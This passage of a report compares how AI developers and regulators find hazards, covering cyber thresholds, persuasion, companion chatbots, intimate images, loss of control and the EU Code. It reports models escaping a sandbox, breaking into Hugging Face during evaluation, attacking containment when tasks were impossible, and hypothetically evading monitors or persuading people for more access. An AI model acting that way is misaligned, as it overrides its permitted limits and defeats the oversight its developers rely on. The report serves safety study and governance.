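| Measurable | Tests can closely track the potential for the harm | No separate criterion |
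| Severe | Death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage | Large-scale, devastating and potentially irreversible effects |
| Net new | Nobody could cause it at that scale or cost, or with those attackers, without frontier AI | Much the same, but without general-purpose AI |
| Instantaneous or irremediable | People feel the harm at once, or there is no feasible way to remedy it | The same |

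The criteria overlap because Meta's earlier framework partly informed OpenAI's, as OpenAI acknowledges. Meta has no separate criterion for measurability, but it requires a scenario that testers can simulate, which serves much of the same purpose.

A harm meets the last criterion if it is either sudden or impossible to repair, so the criterion excludes harms that unfold gradually and that people could at least partly repair. This exclusion is sensible because a developer has time to respond to a slow harm after releasing a model, but the developer has to notice the harm and be willing to act.

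A hazard can be hard to measure without being any less dangerous, and nuclear weapons are an example. OpenAI tracked nuclear threats in 2023 but made them a Research Category in 2025. One reason it gave was that it couldn't fully study nuclear weapons development outside a classified setting.

OpenAI also split its 2023 category of "model autonomy" into three. It kept tracking self-improvement, but moved long-range autonomy and autonomous replication to its Research Categories because their threat models were less mature. Much of the 2025 revision therefore changed how OpenAI handled hazards it already knew about.

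### Cyberattack: years of notice, then days

Both kinds of list included cyberattacks early on. Shevlane and colleagues included cyber-offence among their dangerous capabilities in 2023, and Meta's outcomes include several kinds of attack. In the first version of its Preparedness Framework, published in December 2023, OpenAI (2023) defined four levels of cyber risk. A model would reach the highest level, "Critical", if it could either find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity "across all software projects" without human help, or devise and carry out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets, given only a general goal.

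In 2025 OpenAI changed "all software projects" to "many hardened real-world critical systems". This made the first route much easier to assess, because nobody could test a model on all the software in the world. It also made the threshold easier to reach.

OpenAI's models moved through the levels quickly. On 10 December 2025, Bloomberg reported that the company was planning as though new models could pose a "high" risk (Coulton, 2025). In February 2026, OpenAI released the first model it treated as "High" in cybersecurity. In April, Anthropic limited access to Claude Mythos Preview after its tests showed how well the model could develop exploits. On 7 August, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out "Critical" capabilities in Astra, a conclusion it had reached the night before from evaluations run over the previous few days. It confirmed the rating on 1 September, and its *Safety overview*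 (2026) announced the model's release on 3 September.

OpenAI therefore had less warning at each stage. It first treated a model as "High" about 26 months after defining its levels, and about six months later it could no longer rule out "Critical". Astra was on general release 27 days later.

OpenAI had also left important work until late. In April 2025, it had not yet specified what safeguards a "Critical" model would need, and its rule was to halt further development until it had. It expected to update the framework before any model reached that level. But on 18 August 2026, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) still described the revision as forthcoming. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* reported that most of the existing document dated from 2023.

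Naming the hazard early was still useful because it gave OpenAI a written standard to compare the results with when they came in. The company tightened security and paused work that didn't meet the new requirements, and in September it concluded that Astra's safeguards were sufficient for release. Without a definition, it would have had to argue about what counted as critical while deciding what to do.

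The tests were becoming less informative. OpenAI reports that Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can develop exploits from known vulnerabilities. A perfect score doesn't show how much more a model can do, and OpenAI also suspected that Astra might have seen some of the test material in training. OpenAI built a new version from 20 more recent flaws in V8, a widely used JavaScript engine. During that test, Astra found and used two previously unknown flaws. OpenAI also relied on experts, who had the model attack a hardened browser and operating system.

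The UK AI Security Institute's tests show a similar jump. In April, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to beat the institute's small, weakly defended test network. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range to date* (December 2026) reports that both Astra models compromised the institute's hardest simulated company network in every completed run. GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model, had never succeeded. The conditions favoured the attackers, because the safeguards were off, nobody was defending the network, and a setup error gave the models extra access at the start. The institute still thinks the result supports OpenAI's "Critical" rating.

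Developers cannot use either approach to predict when a listed capability will arrive. They need forecasts for that. OpenAI recognised this in 2023, when it planned to forecast risks to gain lead time for safety and security work. The events of August 2026 suggest that this lead time was too short, even for one of the most widely expected hazards in AI.

### Persuasion: tracked, removed and listed again

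In 2023 OpenAI tracked persuasion on the same four-level scale as cyberattacks. It defined each level by the kind of human persuasion a model could supply at almost no cost. A "Medium" model would be about as persuasive as a typical newspaper opinion piece or a conversation with a random person. OpenAI compared this to hiring a large, cheap, moderately skilled workforce that could help with anything from marketing to scams. A "High" model would match someone who could change opinion across a country, and a "Critical" model could convince almost anyone to act against their own interests.

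These levels are mostly capability-first. OpenAI described how persuasive a model might be, then considered what people could do with it.

In April 2025 OpenAI removed persuasion from the framework. Goldman and Kahn (2025) reported in *OpenAI updated its safety framework* that the company would no longer assess this risk before releasing a model. OpenAI planned to rely instead on its rules for model behaviour, investigations into misuse and limits on political campaigning. It argued that many of the problems needed society-wide solutions and that persuasion did not fit its criteria.

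OpenAI didn't say which of the criteria persuasion failed, so critics had to work it out. Zvi Mowshowitz (2025), in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, could find only one technical explanation, which was that persuasion failed the requirement that a harm be instantaneous or irremediable. Mowshowitz agrees that it makes sense to leave out harms that people can deal with once they start. But persuasion might be impossible to undo, because the people affected would no longer want to undo it.

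This argument is strongest for the "Critical" level of 2023, because a model that could convince almost anyone of anything could also convince people to leave it running. The argument is weaker for an ordinary influence campaign, which investigators can expose and shut down while most of the public remains unconvinced.

The severity criterion may matter more than Mowshowitz suggests. In its explanation, OpenAI refers to its definition of severe harm, which counts deaths, grave injuries and economic damage. A campaign that swung a national election might cause none of these directly, even if it badly damaged democracy. On this reading, persuasion fell outside the framework largely because of how OpenAI measures harm.

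Measurement is a third possible reason. An AI safety researcher outside OpenAI told Goldman and Kahn that persuasion is difficult to evaluate before release, and vaguer than helping someone with a chemical weapon or a cyberattack. A persuasive model isn't necessarily dangerous. Goldman and Kahn mention Cornell and MIT research in which talking with chatbots led people to question conspiracy theories. A test of persuasiveness alone would give a model the same high score for talking people out of a false belief as for talking them into one.

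These objections to a simple threshold are reasonable, but they don't make the hazard less serious. Oren Etzioni, a former head of the Allen Institute for AI, told Goldman and Kahn that the downgrade was a mistake because language models were becoming more persuasive.

Some forms of manipulation stayed in the framework under other categories. OpenAI's Research Category for long-range autonomy includes social engineering when an attack requires it, and the category for undermining safeguards includes deception. The framework would still cover a model that tricked an employee during a cyberattack, but other teams would handle one that misled millions of voters.

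OpenAI brought back the wider hazard in May 2026 in its *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to explain how the company meets new AI laws. "Harmful manipulation" now covers influence operations, election interference and other coordinated attempts to manipulate public opinion. OpenAI calls its approach exploratory. It defines three risk tiers each for cyber offence, weapons and loss of control, but none for manipulation. It believes monitoring after release may work better than testing beforehand.

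Persuasion is therefore on a published list again, but that list is not part of the Preparedness Framework and does not include the risk levels OpenAI defined for persuasion in 2023. OpenAI knew about the hazard throughout, so a better search for hazards would not have prevented any of these changes.

### Emotional dependence on companion chatbots

Researchers described a similar hazard before ChatGPT existed. *Ethical and social risks of harm from Language Models* (Weidinger, Mellor and colleagues, 2021) warned that people might see conversational agents as human-like and trust or rely on them too much. The warning concerned misplaced trust more than loneliness or distress, but it would have given an analyst a good reason to study companion chatbots.

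OpenAI's 2023 levels for persuasion partly covered this hazard, since they included one-to-one conversation. But they concerned whether a model could change what people believe or do, and a user can become attached to a chatbot without changing any belief. By April 2025 OpenAI was studying the "relational capabilities" of its models, including their effects on emotional well-being, but outside the Preparedness Framework. Since at least that date, then, OpenAI had deliberately excluded the hazard from the framework, not missed it.

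Futurism reported in *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy* (October 2026) that Character.AI, a companion service, had faced lawsuits over the deaths of users who were minors. Such lawsuits give developers a concrete harm to investigate, although they don't establish that a chatbot caused a death.

Such a harm could be very large and still fail the criteria. Suppose 20 million people use a companion service, and it gravely harms one in every 10,000. That is 2,000 people, enough to count as severe under OpenAI's definition. But the cases would occur one at a time, perhaps over years, and the company could change the service once it recognised the problem. The hazard would probably fail the test of being instantaneous or irremediable, even though some of the injuries were permanent.

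The 2026 governance framework sets a lower threshold. Its definition of systemic risk includes a model materially contributing to more than 50 deaths, or to $1 billion in losses, from a single incident. The 2,000 cases in the example would still not meet this part of the definition, because each would be a separate incident.

Leaving a gradual harm to other teams is reasonable only if those teams can detect it. If a chatbot gravely harms one user in 10,000, a trial of 1,000 users has less than a 10% chance of including anyone it gravely harms (1 − 0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.095). Even if the trial did include such a person, the researchers would struggle to tell whether the chatbot was responsible. The company would have a better chance of finding the pattern after release, when it could look across millions of users.

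Total harm also doesn't show who suffers it. Courtney Radsch, who works on AI ethics at several research organisations, told Goldman and Kahn that persuasion could be "existentially dangerous" to individuals such as children. Radsch was criticising the removal of persuasion, but the point applies at least as well to companions. A service that is harmless for nearly all adults but dangerous for a small group of lonely teenagers would look safe on average.

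### Intimate images made without consent

Sexual images of real people, made without their consent, are a different kind of excluded hazard. Nobody needs to search for this hazard, because people were already making such images before 2023 with older and more specialised AI tools. Bengio and colleagues describe the harm as well documented, but observe that safety frameworks emphasise it less than other risks. Neither OpenAI's Tracked Categories nor Meta's catastrophic outcomes include it.

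Unlike emotional dependence, it arguably meets the criterion of being instantaneous or irremediable. A victim may suffer as soon as an image circulates, and nobody can reliably delete every copy. The capability is also fairly easy to test, since a developer can check whether its model will produce such images and how easily users can get around the safeguards.

Severity is the main obstacle to including these images in OpenAI's framework. Each image can do lasting damage to one person, but it doesn't kill thousands of people or cost hundreds of billions of dollars. OpenAI says that it set the bar this high so that the most severe risks would get enough attention, and that its wider safety work covers many less severe harms. Another team can therefore be working on a hazard that the framework leaves out.

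The total harm might still be very large, but Bengio and colleagues note that there is little systematic data on how common or severe such abuse is. This makes the hazard hard to compare with others, and a developer that ranks hazards by known total harm could put it near the bottom simply because its victims have not been systematically counted.

Capability thresholds are also poorly suited to this hazard. They are designed to detect when a new model can do something that earlier ones couldn't, but an abuser may need only a cheap older model. How advanced the model is matters less than whether the service refuses such requests (a propensity) and whether it lets people upload photographs of others (an affordance).

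### Models that reached outside systems

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed two incidents on consecutive days. In the first, a pre-release model escaped its sandbox, an isolated environment for testing, and posted to the code-sharing site GitHub (Axios, *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models*, 2026). OpenAI paused the model. In the second, models that OpenAI was evaluating broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI called it an "unprecedented cyber incident" (Fatimah, *OpenAI says its AI model went rogue and hacked startup*, 2026). According to Axios, Anthropic then found evidence that its own models had also breached real systems during evaluations.

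OpenAI had described the general hazard 15 months earlier, working forward from capabilities. In its 2025 framework, it warned that a model with strong cyber skills and long-range autonomy might bypass sandboxes or monitoring, which could make it harder for the company to track and reduce every other risk. Even in 2023, one of OpenAI's definitions of "Critical" autonomy was a model's ability to copy itself out of the company's control.

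Meta reached a similar concern by starting from outcomes. When it added loss of control to its framework in April 2026, it listed failures of the controls that developers rely on, such as losing the ability to monitor a model while it operates. It didn't list the disasters that might follow, because it considered many of them impossible to foresee. It also noted that these control failures could occur during internal use as easily as after a release.

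Both approaches had therefore identified the general hazard, and developers were also measuring the capability. In the Hugging Face incident, the models were taking a test of their ability to exploit software. But the published lists did not include this particular path, in which a test of hacking ability became a real attack on another company.

OpenAI's monitoring reflected the same gap. It had concentrated on large training runs and on models that its own staff were using, which the company considered the most dangerous settings. OpenAI acknowledges that it did not monitor every training or test run in which models used tools. It later tested its safeguards for released products and concluded that they would have prevented the incident. The main mistake was apparently misjudging where those safeguards were needed, which is a question of affordances.

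OpenAI has since built a test based on the incident. It gives models very hard or impossible tasks and checks whether they try to attack the surrounding security infrastructure instead. GPT-5.6 Sol tried in 56% of tests with its production safeguards off, while Astra never did. This is encouraging, but the test checks for a path OpenAI already knew about. Bengio and colleagues also warn that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use, so good behaviour in a simulation is weaker evidence than it used to be.

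OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) says the company paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model gained limited internet access. OpenAI now runs frontier training without live internet access and has its strongest models continually test the containment.

### Hindsight and the choice of cases

Even a vague warning can look like a prediction after an incident, so it is fairer to judge warnings by whether they made clear at the time what people should do differently. The "Critical" cyber threshold did this, because it specified what to measure and what had to follow. OpenAI's 2025 passage about models bypassing sandboxes, which seems prescient now, did so only partly. It came with a requirement for safeguards against misaligned models in large-scale internal use, but a test run doesn't obviously count as such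 use, and the passage did not lead the company to monitor every test.

Long lists deserve particular suspicion. A developer that listed all 57,000 combinations of capabilities, actors and targets from the earlier example could claim to have anticipated almost anything, but the list would have been of little use to testers unless it singled out the important ones.

All five hazards in these cases were on somebody's list in some form. This doesn't mean that developers rarely miss hazards, because the cases can't include a hazard that everyone has missed and that hasn't yet caused a recognisable incident.

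Successes are also hard to see. In June 2025, as its models approached the "High" threshold for biology, OpenAI announced stronger safeguards and more testing. The public may never find out whether these have stopped someone from making a weapon, since the record would look the same if nobody had tried.

OpenAI also appears in these cases more often than its competitors, partly because it has published several versions of its policies and explained many of the changes. Outsiders can see that it stopped tracking persuasion in 2025 only because it had published four levels for it in 2023. If a company had considered persuasion privately and never listed it, outsiders could not have told whether it had excluded persuasion deliberately or overlooked it.

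## Models with no single intended use

Before the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI appears to have misjudged which settings needed safeguards. Safety engineers usually define a system's setting before they look for hazards. Ziosi and colleagues describe the standard first step as stating what the system is for, who will probably use it, where it will operate and where its boundaries lie. Nobody can describe all this briefly for a general-purpose model.

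In *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety*, McDermid, Jia and Habli (2025) use a humanoid robot to explain why the setting matters. In a care home, the robot may have to touch frail people who move unpredictably, so its makers need to limit the force it can use. In a factory, the people most at risk are probably maintenance staff, and the most important precaution may be a way to switch off the robot's autonomy before they start work. An engineer who knew only the robot's lifting capacity and top speed wouldn't know which precaution to choose.

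Engineers sometimes analyse a part before they know where it will be used. ISO 26262, a safety standard for cars, calls such a part a "safety element out of context". McDermid and colleagues found this difficult even for an electric motor. A car might have a motor at every wheel, one motor on the rear axle and two at the front, or motors only at the rear, and covering all the possibilities was more complex than analysing an actual design.

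A general-purpose model can be set up in far more ways than a motor. If a customer can turn ten tools and permissions on or off independently, there are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 combinations, even before considering who the users are. The design also changes, because developers keep updating their models and users can adapt them. However, the customer has to analyse only the combination they have chosen.

### The argument over context

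McDermid and colleagues call analyzing a system in its context of use "downstream" safety. They call AI developers' usual approach "upstream" safety, because it treats risk as an aspect of capability and generally assesses risk without a context of use.

Upstream safety resembles capability-first work, but whether analysts work upstream or downstream doesn't determine whether they start from capabilities or threats. Downstream engineers use FMEA to work forward from failures and fault trees to work back from harms. An upstream developer can also work back from a harm while knowing little about where customers will use its model. The argument over context is therefore mostly about what analysts need to know, whichever direction they work in.

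McDermid and colleagues say that Google DeepMind's Critical Capability Levels aren't hazards in downstream terms. A model that can acquire resources and run more copies of itself might cause many kinds of harm, but it might also produce pictures of cats or search for signs of cancer. McDermid and colleagues think nobody can assess the risk or the benefit without knowing the application.

They make a similar point about test results. A downstream engineer might aim for no more than one unsafe failure in a million hours, whereas attempts to bypass a model's safeguards can succeed tens of percent of the time. How alarming that success rate is depends on what people use the model for.

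The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor had already taken this argument further in *AI safety is not a model property* (2024). They argue that, with a few exceptions, questions about a model's safety are meaningless unless they specify a context. A phishing email, for example, may only ask someone to open an attachment before a deadline. The malicious part is the attachment, and the model that wrote the email has no access to it. To avoid ever writing a phishing email, the model would have to refuse to write emails. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore want most defences against misuse, such as email scanners and blocklists of malicious web addresses, to be outside the model.

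A safety case is a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe in a given context. In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) criticise AI developers and researchers for concentrating their safety cases on novel hazardous capabilities and the decision to deploy. They point out that an aircraft is safe because engineers made careful decisions throughout its development, not because it didn't crash in testing.

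Feakins and colleagues also object to defining hazards by catastrophic harm. Under such a definition, giving a system a goal that doesn't match what its developers wanted might count as a hazard only when the damage could reach billions of dollars. A developer could then disregard the fault while its effects were small, when it would be easiest to fix.

These criticisms are reasonable, but they aren't independent, because Habli co-wrote both papers. Feakins and colleagues also find it hard to avoid capabilities themselves. They define a hazardous event as an event that can cause harm, but one of their two examples is "CBRN capabilities" (chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear), which aren't events. They had little else to name because they had no particular use to describe.

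### What a developer can do before it knows the uses

The main reason to look for hazards in the model itself is that a developer has to decide whether to release it before customers have found most of its uses, and can't recall an open model afterwards. In *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property*, Cullen O'Keefe (2024) replied to Narayanan and Kapoor that some safety measures belong in the model and others in the system or setting around it, and that blanket statements excluding either are unhelpful.

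Some capabilities are dangerous in many settings. McDermid and colleagues describe the ability to accelerate AI research as a potential "common cause" of the other dangerous capabilities on DeepMind's list, because it could help produce models that have all of them. A developer that limits such a capability reduces many hazards at once, while a hospital or bank that uses the model can protect only itself.

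The two sides disagree less than the titles of their papers suggest. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that a model should refuse to produce sexual images of children, which are harmful however they are used. They treated nonconsensual intimate images as another exception until a reader pointed out that a model can't tell whether the person in the image consented. They still think it is worthwhile for a model to refuse all requests for nude images, but not all requests for emails.

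The difference between these two cases is the cost of refusing. Suppose a fraction *p* of the people who make a certain kind of request are malicious. Refusing everyone prevents an average harm *H* for each malicious request and loses an average benefit *B* for each legitimate one. Refusal is worthwhile if

*p* × *H* > (1 − *p*) × *B*

If one in 10,000 requests for a business email comes from a fraudster, refusing them all is justified only if the average fraudulent email does more than 9,999 times as much harm as an ordinary one does good. Most people ignore most phishing emails, so refusing would do more harm than good. Detailed help with making a dangerous pathogen might do so much harm that refusing is right even if only one requester in a million is malicious. The developer needs to know roughly who makes such requests, but not the context of each one.

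*H* should include only the harm the model adds. Narayanan and Kapoor helped assess this for open models, and reported a low additional risk from automated vulnerability detection but a substantial one from intimate images. The finding on vulnerability detection may not hold for newer models such as Claude Mythos Preview.

A developer can also reduce *p* by checking who its users are. *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma* (2025) proposes verifying users' identities or institutional affiliations, because users can easily fake the context in a request. A verified virology laboratory could then receive an answer that the model refuses to give unverified users.

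*Position* (2026) recommends hard limits on AI capabilities, which should hold even when someone tries to get around them. Developers would apply these limits to the training data, the model and its use, because any one of these layers can fail. According to the paper, this is difficult when the same knowledge has good and bad uses, or when a model can combine separate pieces of knowledge into something new.

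Narayanan and Kapoor's own advice includes some capability-first work. They want red teams to give early warning of what attackers could do with the best models, such as automating a whole cyberattack. They oppose using the results to declare a model safe, or relying on its refusals to keep it safe. *Common ground between AI 2027 & AI as normal technology* (Kapoor and colleagues, 2025) similarly concludes that safety can't rely solely on how developers train a model, and recommends preventing AI from autonomously controlling critical systems.

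### Matching the approach to the hazard

How much context an analyst needs depends on the kind of hazard. The Centre for Future Generations' *We have no Science of safe AI* summarises an international scientific report that divides AI risks into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks. The malfunctions category ranges from products that fail in the wrong environment to loss of control over autonomous systems. Analysts need to treat these two separately because people have long experience of faulty products and almost none of losing control of an AI system.

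| Kind of hazard | Most useful starting point | Who can best do the analysis |
|---|---|---|
| Deliberate misuse | The harm an attacker wants to cause | Developers, with experts on that harm |
| Accidents in ordinary use | A harm in one particular setting | The organisation using the model, with information from the developer |
| Harms from mass adoption | A capability, and what happens if millions of people use it | Developers, regulators and outside researchers |
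| Loss of control | The failure of a means of control | Developers |

Threat-model-first work suits deliberate misuse because attackers have goals, and their goals determine the steps they need to take. For example, an analyst who starts from the theft of money through phishing can trace the email, the false web page, the stolen password and the bank transfer, and look for a defence at each step, whereas starting from a model's ability to write emails would identify only the email.

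But attackers' methods can change quickly as AI capabilities improve. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) describes two cases that Anthropic reported. In early 2025, a criminal with limited technical skills used an AI coding agent to steal data from 17 organisations in a month and demand ransoms. By November, Anthropic had found a Chinese state-sponsored group that used AI to carry out 80–90% of the tactical work in a spying campaign. Analysts who wrote a threat model after the first case might have assumed that a person would direct each stage. They can use regular capability tests to learn when to revisit such an assumption.

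Starting from the harm also helps with accidents in ordinary use, even though there is no attacker. A hospital worried about a pump delivering the wrong dose knows its pumps, staff and patients, so it can work back to the model errors that could cause this, although the developer knows more about how the model tends to fail.

McDermid and colleagues suggest that developers describe these tendencies in general terms and customers work out what they mean in their own settings. One such tendency is to perform worse when conditions differ from those in the training data. A company that trained a self-driving car in France could then ask whether German road signs would make it drive unsafely, and a company that trained one in the United States could ask the same about British roads. McDermid and colleagues say the details need research. Under their proposal, developers would work forward from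 weaknesses and customers would work back from accidents, so each group would use the approach it has the knowledge for.

Analysts can find harms from mass adoption more easily if they start from a capability and imagine that everyone has it. Narayanan and Kapoor observe that a realistic photograph or video is no longer good evidence that something happened, because anyone could have made it with AI. No single image caused this, and many of the people making images did not intend to deceive anyone. An analyst working back from Meta's catastrophes would probably not find such a harm, because Meta's criteria exclude harms that develop gradually and that people can partly repair.

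Mass adoption can also turn small failures into a large one. Suppose 100 travel companies have separate booking systems, each with a 1% chance of failing on any day. On average one system fails each day, and they almost never all fail together. Now suppose all 100 systems depend on the same model and fail only when it fails, on 1% of days. Each system fails as often as before, but now they all fail at once. Testing one company's system would show the same failure rate in both cases. McDermid and colleagues suggest that national AI regulators examine such failures across sectors, while existing regulators deal with those in their own industries.

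### Loss of control

Meta defines loss of control as a situation in which people lose, and can't feasibly regain, the ability to direct, modify, contain or shut down AI systems that could have a significant effect on the world. The final harms that could result are hard to list. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025) assessed 40 published scenarios, with outcomes ranging from large power cuts to human extinction. The extinction scenarios were less common than those in which people eventually contain the damage, and harder to describe clearly because so much about them is unknown.

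Starting from capabilities is difficult too. Stix and colleagues found no consensus on which capabilities a model would need to cause loss of control, what skills make up each one, or what level would be dangerous. Researchers disagree, for example, about whether the risks from autonomous replication depend on a model being able to copy itself. There is also no agreed way to judge combinations of capabilities.

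Meta starts between the two, with the means that people use to keep control. Its threat modelling found that many paths to loss of control go through the failure of the same few mechanisms. Meta currently treats two such failures as catastrophic outcomes:

- **Losing the ability to evaluate a model before deployment.** AI development might produce new capabilities and behaviours faster than a company can evaluate them, or a model's behaviour in tests might consistently fail to predict its behaviour in use.
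- **Losing the ability to monitor a model in operation.** An AI might disable or corrupt the monitoring, or adapt its behaviour so that the monitoring doesn't detect what it is doing.

Meta works back from these scenarios to the capabilities a model would need, such as doing AI research autonomously or recognising that it is being evaluated. It then tests for them in two stages, as it does for cyberattacks. In the first stage, for example, it checks whether a model can consistently complete software tasks that would take a professional at least two hours. If the model can, Meta gives it harder tests, including research tasks that a senior engineer improving AI at Meta would typically do.

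Meta also looks at how fast AI as a whole is advancing. One sign of substantial acceleration would be models reaching the top of at least two recent benchmarks in each of several fields within six months of the benchmarks' publication.

A model's tendencies matter more here than in Meta's other domains. A criminal committing fraud supplies the intent, so the model needs only the ability, but most of these scenarios may involve no criminal, and the danger then depends partly on how the model tends to behave. Meta therefore plans to measure tendencies such as deception, as well as abilities, once a model passes the first stage.

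Systems-theoretic process analysis (STPA), a method used in aviation and other high-hazard industries, helps to show whether this is still threat-model-first. STPA separates *losses*, the harms that people find unacceptable, from *hazards*, the system states that lead to a loss under worst-case conditions (Mylius, 2025, *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA*). By these definitions, Meta's outcomes for loss of control are hazards. Being unable to monitor a model injures nobody unless the model then does something harmful. Meta assumes in a footnote that catastrophic harm would eventually follow, because it isn't realistic to expect an AI system always to perform as intended.

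Meta's approach is still threat-model-first, since it works back from something to prevent, through scenarios, to capabilities. But it starts one step before the harm in the causal chain, and the footnote replaces an explanation of how the harm would follow. Nuclear engineers also study how a reactor core could be damaged separately from how radiation would then reach people. However, they complete both studies, whereas Meta does only the equivalent of the first.

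This is practical because a company can list its own means of control much more easily than every possible catastrophe. But without the later steps, Meta cannot say how much worse it would be to lose track of a model that manages a power grid than of one that answers customers' questions.

The list of controls can also have gaps. In April 2026 Meta named two more failures that it could not assess rigorously without further research. One was the loss of people's capacity to oversee AI, which might happen gradually as they came to depend on it and lost their skills. The other was the loss of containment. Three months later, a model escaped from OpenAI's sandbox.

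OpenAI's experience also suggests that Meta's monitoring scenarios leave out a way monitoring can fail. In both scenarios an AI defeats a monitor, but OpenAI had left some tests unmonitored. An engineer drawing a fault tree for "monitoring fails" would probably have included tests that were run without monitoring.

### A new hazard from an unchanged model

The danger from losing control of a model depends heavily on what it is connected to. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* identifies three features of a model's setting: how critical the connected systems are, what resources and channels the model can reach, and what it has permission to do. Stix and colleagues likewise separate permissions from other affordances. For example, a model might be able to reach a social media site but have permission only to read posts, or have permission to publish but no connection to the site.

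They focus on these features partly because people can change them now, without waiting for researchers to agree on which capabilities matter. A military might use the same model to transcribe old documents or to help select targets, and only the second use would count as high-stakes.

An affordance can create a hazard by itself. In an invented example, a company uses a model to process 20,000 invoices a month, and the model misreads the amount on one in 5,000. At first the model only drafts payments, and a clerk catches three of its four monthly errors. The company then lets the model pay suppliers directly, and later raises the limit on each payment.

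| What the model may do | Misread invoices | Wrong payments | Most the company could lose in a month |
|---|---|---|---|
| Draft payments of up to $1,000 for a clerk to approve | 4 | 1 | $1,000 |
| Make payments of up to $1,000 | 4 | 4 | $4,000 |
| Make payments of up to $100,000 | 4 | 4 | $400,000 |

The model reads invoices equally well in every row, so a capability test would give the same score throughout, even though the possible loss is 400 times larger in the last row than in the first.

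So far the company has only made an existing hazard worse. Suppose it now lets the model update suppliers' bank details when it receives an emailed request from them. The model could already understand such an email, but the permission alone creates a new hazard, because a fraudster who impersonates a supplier can now redirect payments.

An analyst could find this hazard by starting from stolen payments and asking who can change an account number, or by considering each new permission together with what the model can already do. Stix and colleagues recommend something close to the second approach, asking organisations to consider every action that an affordance could enable and to grant only the permissions a task needs.

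The developer may never learn that the customer has allowed the model to redirect payments. Meta says it will update its published risk assessment if it deploys a model with more affordances, but in the invoice example, the customer made every change. The customer may not know how easily an email can deceive the model, a weakness the developer may know about.

Stix and colleagues expect businesses and governments to grant models more permissions as the models improve, because a model that can act is more useful than one that can only advise. They add that a sufficiently capable future system might persuade people to give it more access. An organisation that reviewed permissions only when it installed a new model would miss hazards that arose between installations.

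## How developers and regulators combine the two

In the European Union, giving a model new permissions can be enough to require a new risk assessment. Under the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), a company has to update its safety report when a model's capabilities, tools or uses change so much that the report's conclusions may no longer hold. If the company changes the model itself, it must finish the new assessment before releasing the change.

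The Code also specifies where developers should start looking for hazards, as do a California law and a set of US federal guidelines. These starting points differ, and developers have adopted some of them in their own frameworks.

### The European Union's Code of Practice

Signing the Code is voluntary, but gives a company a way to show that it complies with the EU's AI Act. The Code's safety and security chapter covers only the most advanced models. The experts who led the drafting assumed it would apply to about 5 to 15 companies, according to their statement published with the Future of Life Institute's online edition, *Safety & Security Chapter*.

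A developer identifies risks in four steps:

1. It lists risks of five broad types: to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole. It draws on outside research, on what it knows about this model and similar ones, and on past incidents and near misses.
2. It analyses the nature and sources of each risk and decides which are "systemic".
3. It adds four risks that the Code specifies for every such model: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyber offence; and harmful manipulation.
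4. It writes scenarios for every risk on the resulting list.

This is mostly threat-model-first work. Capabilities come in at step 2, where the Code lists 14 of them as possible sources of risk, along with 10 propensities and 13 affordances and other features of a model's setting. The capabilities include ordinary ones that Shevlane and colleagues left off their 2023 list, such as using tools and learning new tasks. The propensities include unreliability and collusion with other AI systems, and the affordances include the number of users and the degree of human oversight. The lists are mainly for examining risks that the developer has already written down, though an analyst could also take each entry and ask what harm it might lead to.

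The Code gives a broad range of example risks to consider, including public mental health and intimate images made without consent, so an analyst following it would at least have to think about two hazards that OpenAI's tracked categories leave out. But a systemic risk must also be specific to capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. Intimate images would probably fail this test because people can make them with older tools. Emotional dependence is harder to judge, since simple chatbots can cause it but a model with a better memory might make it much more common.

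The Code also requires developers to include open-ended tests that look for "unexpected behaviours, capability boundaries, or emergent properties". This is its clearest capability-first requirement, but it applies to the analysis of risks already on the list. For example, testers studying cyberattacks might notice that a model is very good at imitating voices. A careful company would then go back and write scenarios for impersonation. The Code gives companies ample opportunity to do this, but does not specifically require a new scenario for each surprising ability.

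According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, developers must repeat the process until every identified risk is acceptable. If all the risks on the first list are acceptable, this rule does not prompt another search, but other rules do. Developers must monitor their models after release, and they usually have to update the reports on their most capable models at least every six months. A serious incident or near miss involving a similar model can also be grounds for an update, so a break-in by one company's model could require its competitors to reassess theirs.

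A developer can skip some of this work, including testing by outside evaluators, if a new model is "similarly safe or safer" than one it has already assessed. To qualify, the new model must raise no materially different scenario, score no higher on relevant benchmarks (apart from negligible differences), and have no other known difference, such as new affordances, that would materially increase the risk. This exemption combines the two approaches more closely than the main procedure, because either a new scenario or greater capability is enough to disqualify a model.

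For each of the four specified risks, the Code also requires a developer to define measurable tiers of capability, at least one of which the model has not reached, and to estimate when it will have a model that passes the highest tier reached so far. A published estimate would have been useful before OpenAI's cyber results in August 2026. OpenAI's public governance framework doesn't define the required tiers for manipulation. OpenAI may have given them to regulators privately, since the Code requires companies to publish only a summary. It's also possible that the Code requires a measurement nobody yet knows how to make.

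Regulators also need to notice new capabilities. The experts who led the drafting worried that nobody at the EU's AI Office was responsible for tracking frontier AI developments and working out what they meant for the office, so they recommended a unit to do this. Without one, the office might learn about new capabilities mainly from the companies it supervises.

### California's definition of catastrophe

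California's Senate Bill 53 starts from the harm. The text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an entry in a database of AI policy documents, defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage or loss. The harm must come from a single incident in which the model does at least one of three things:

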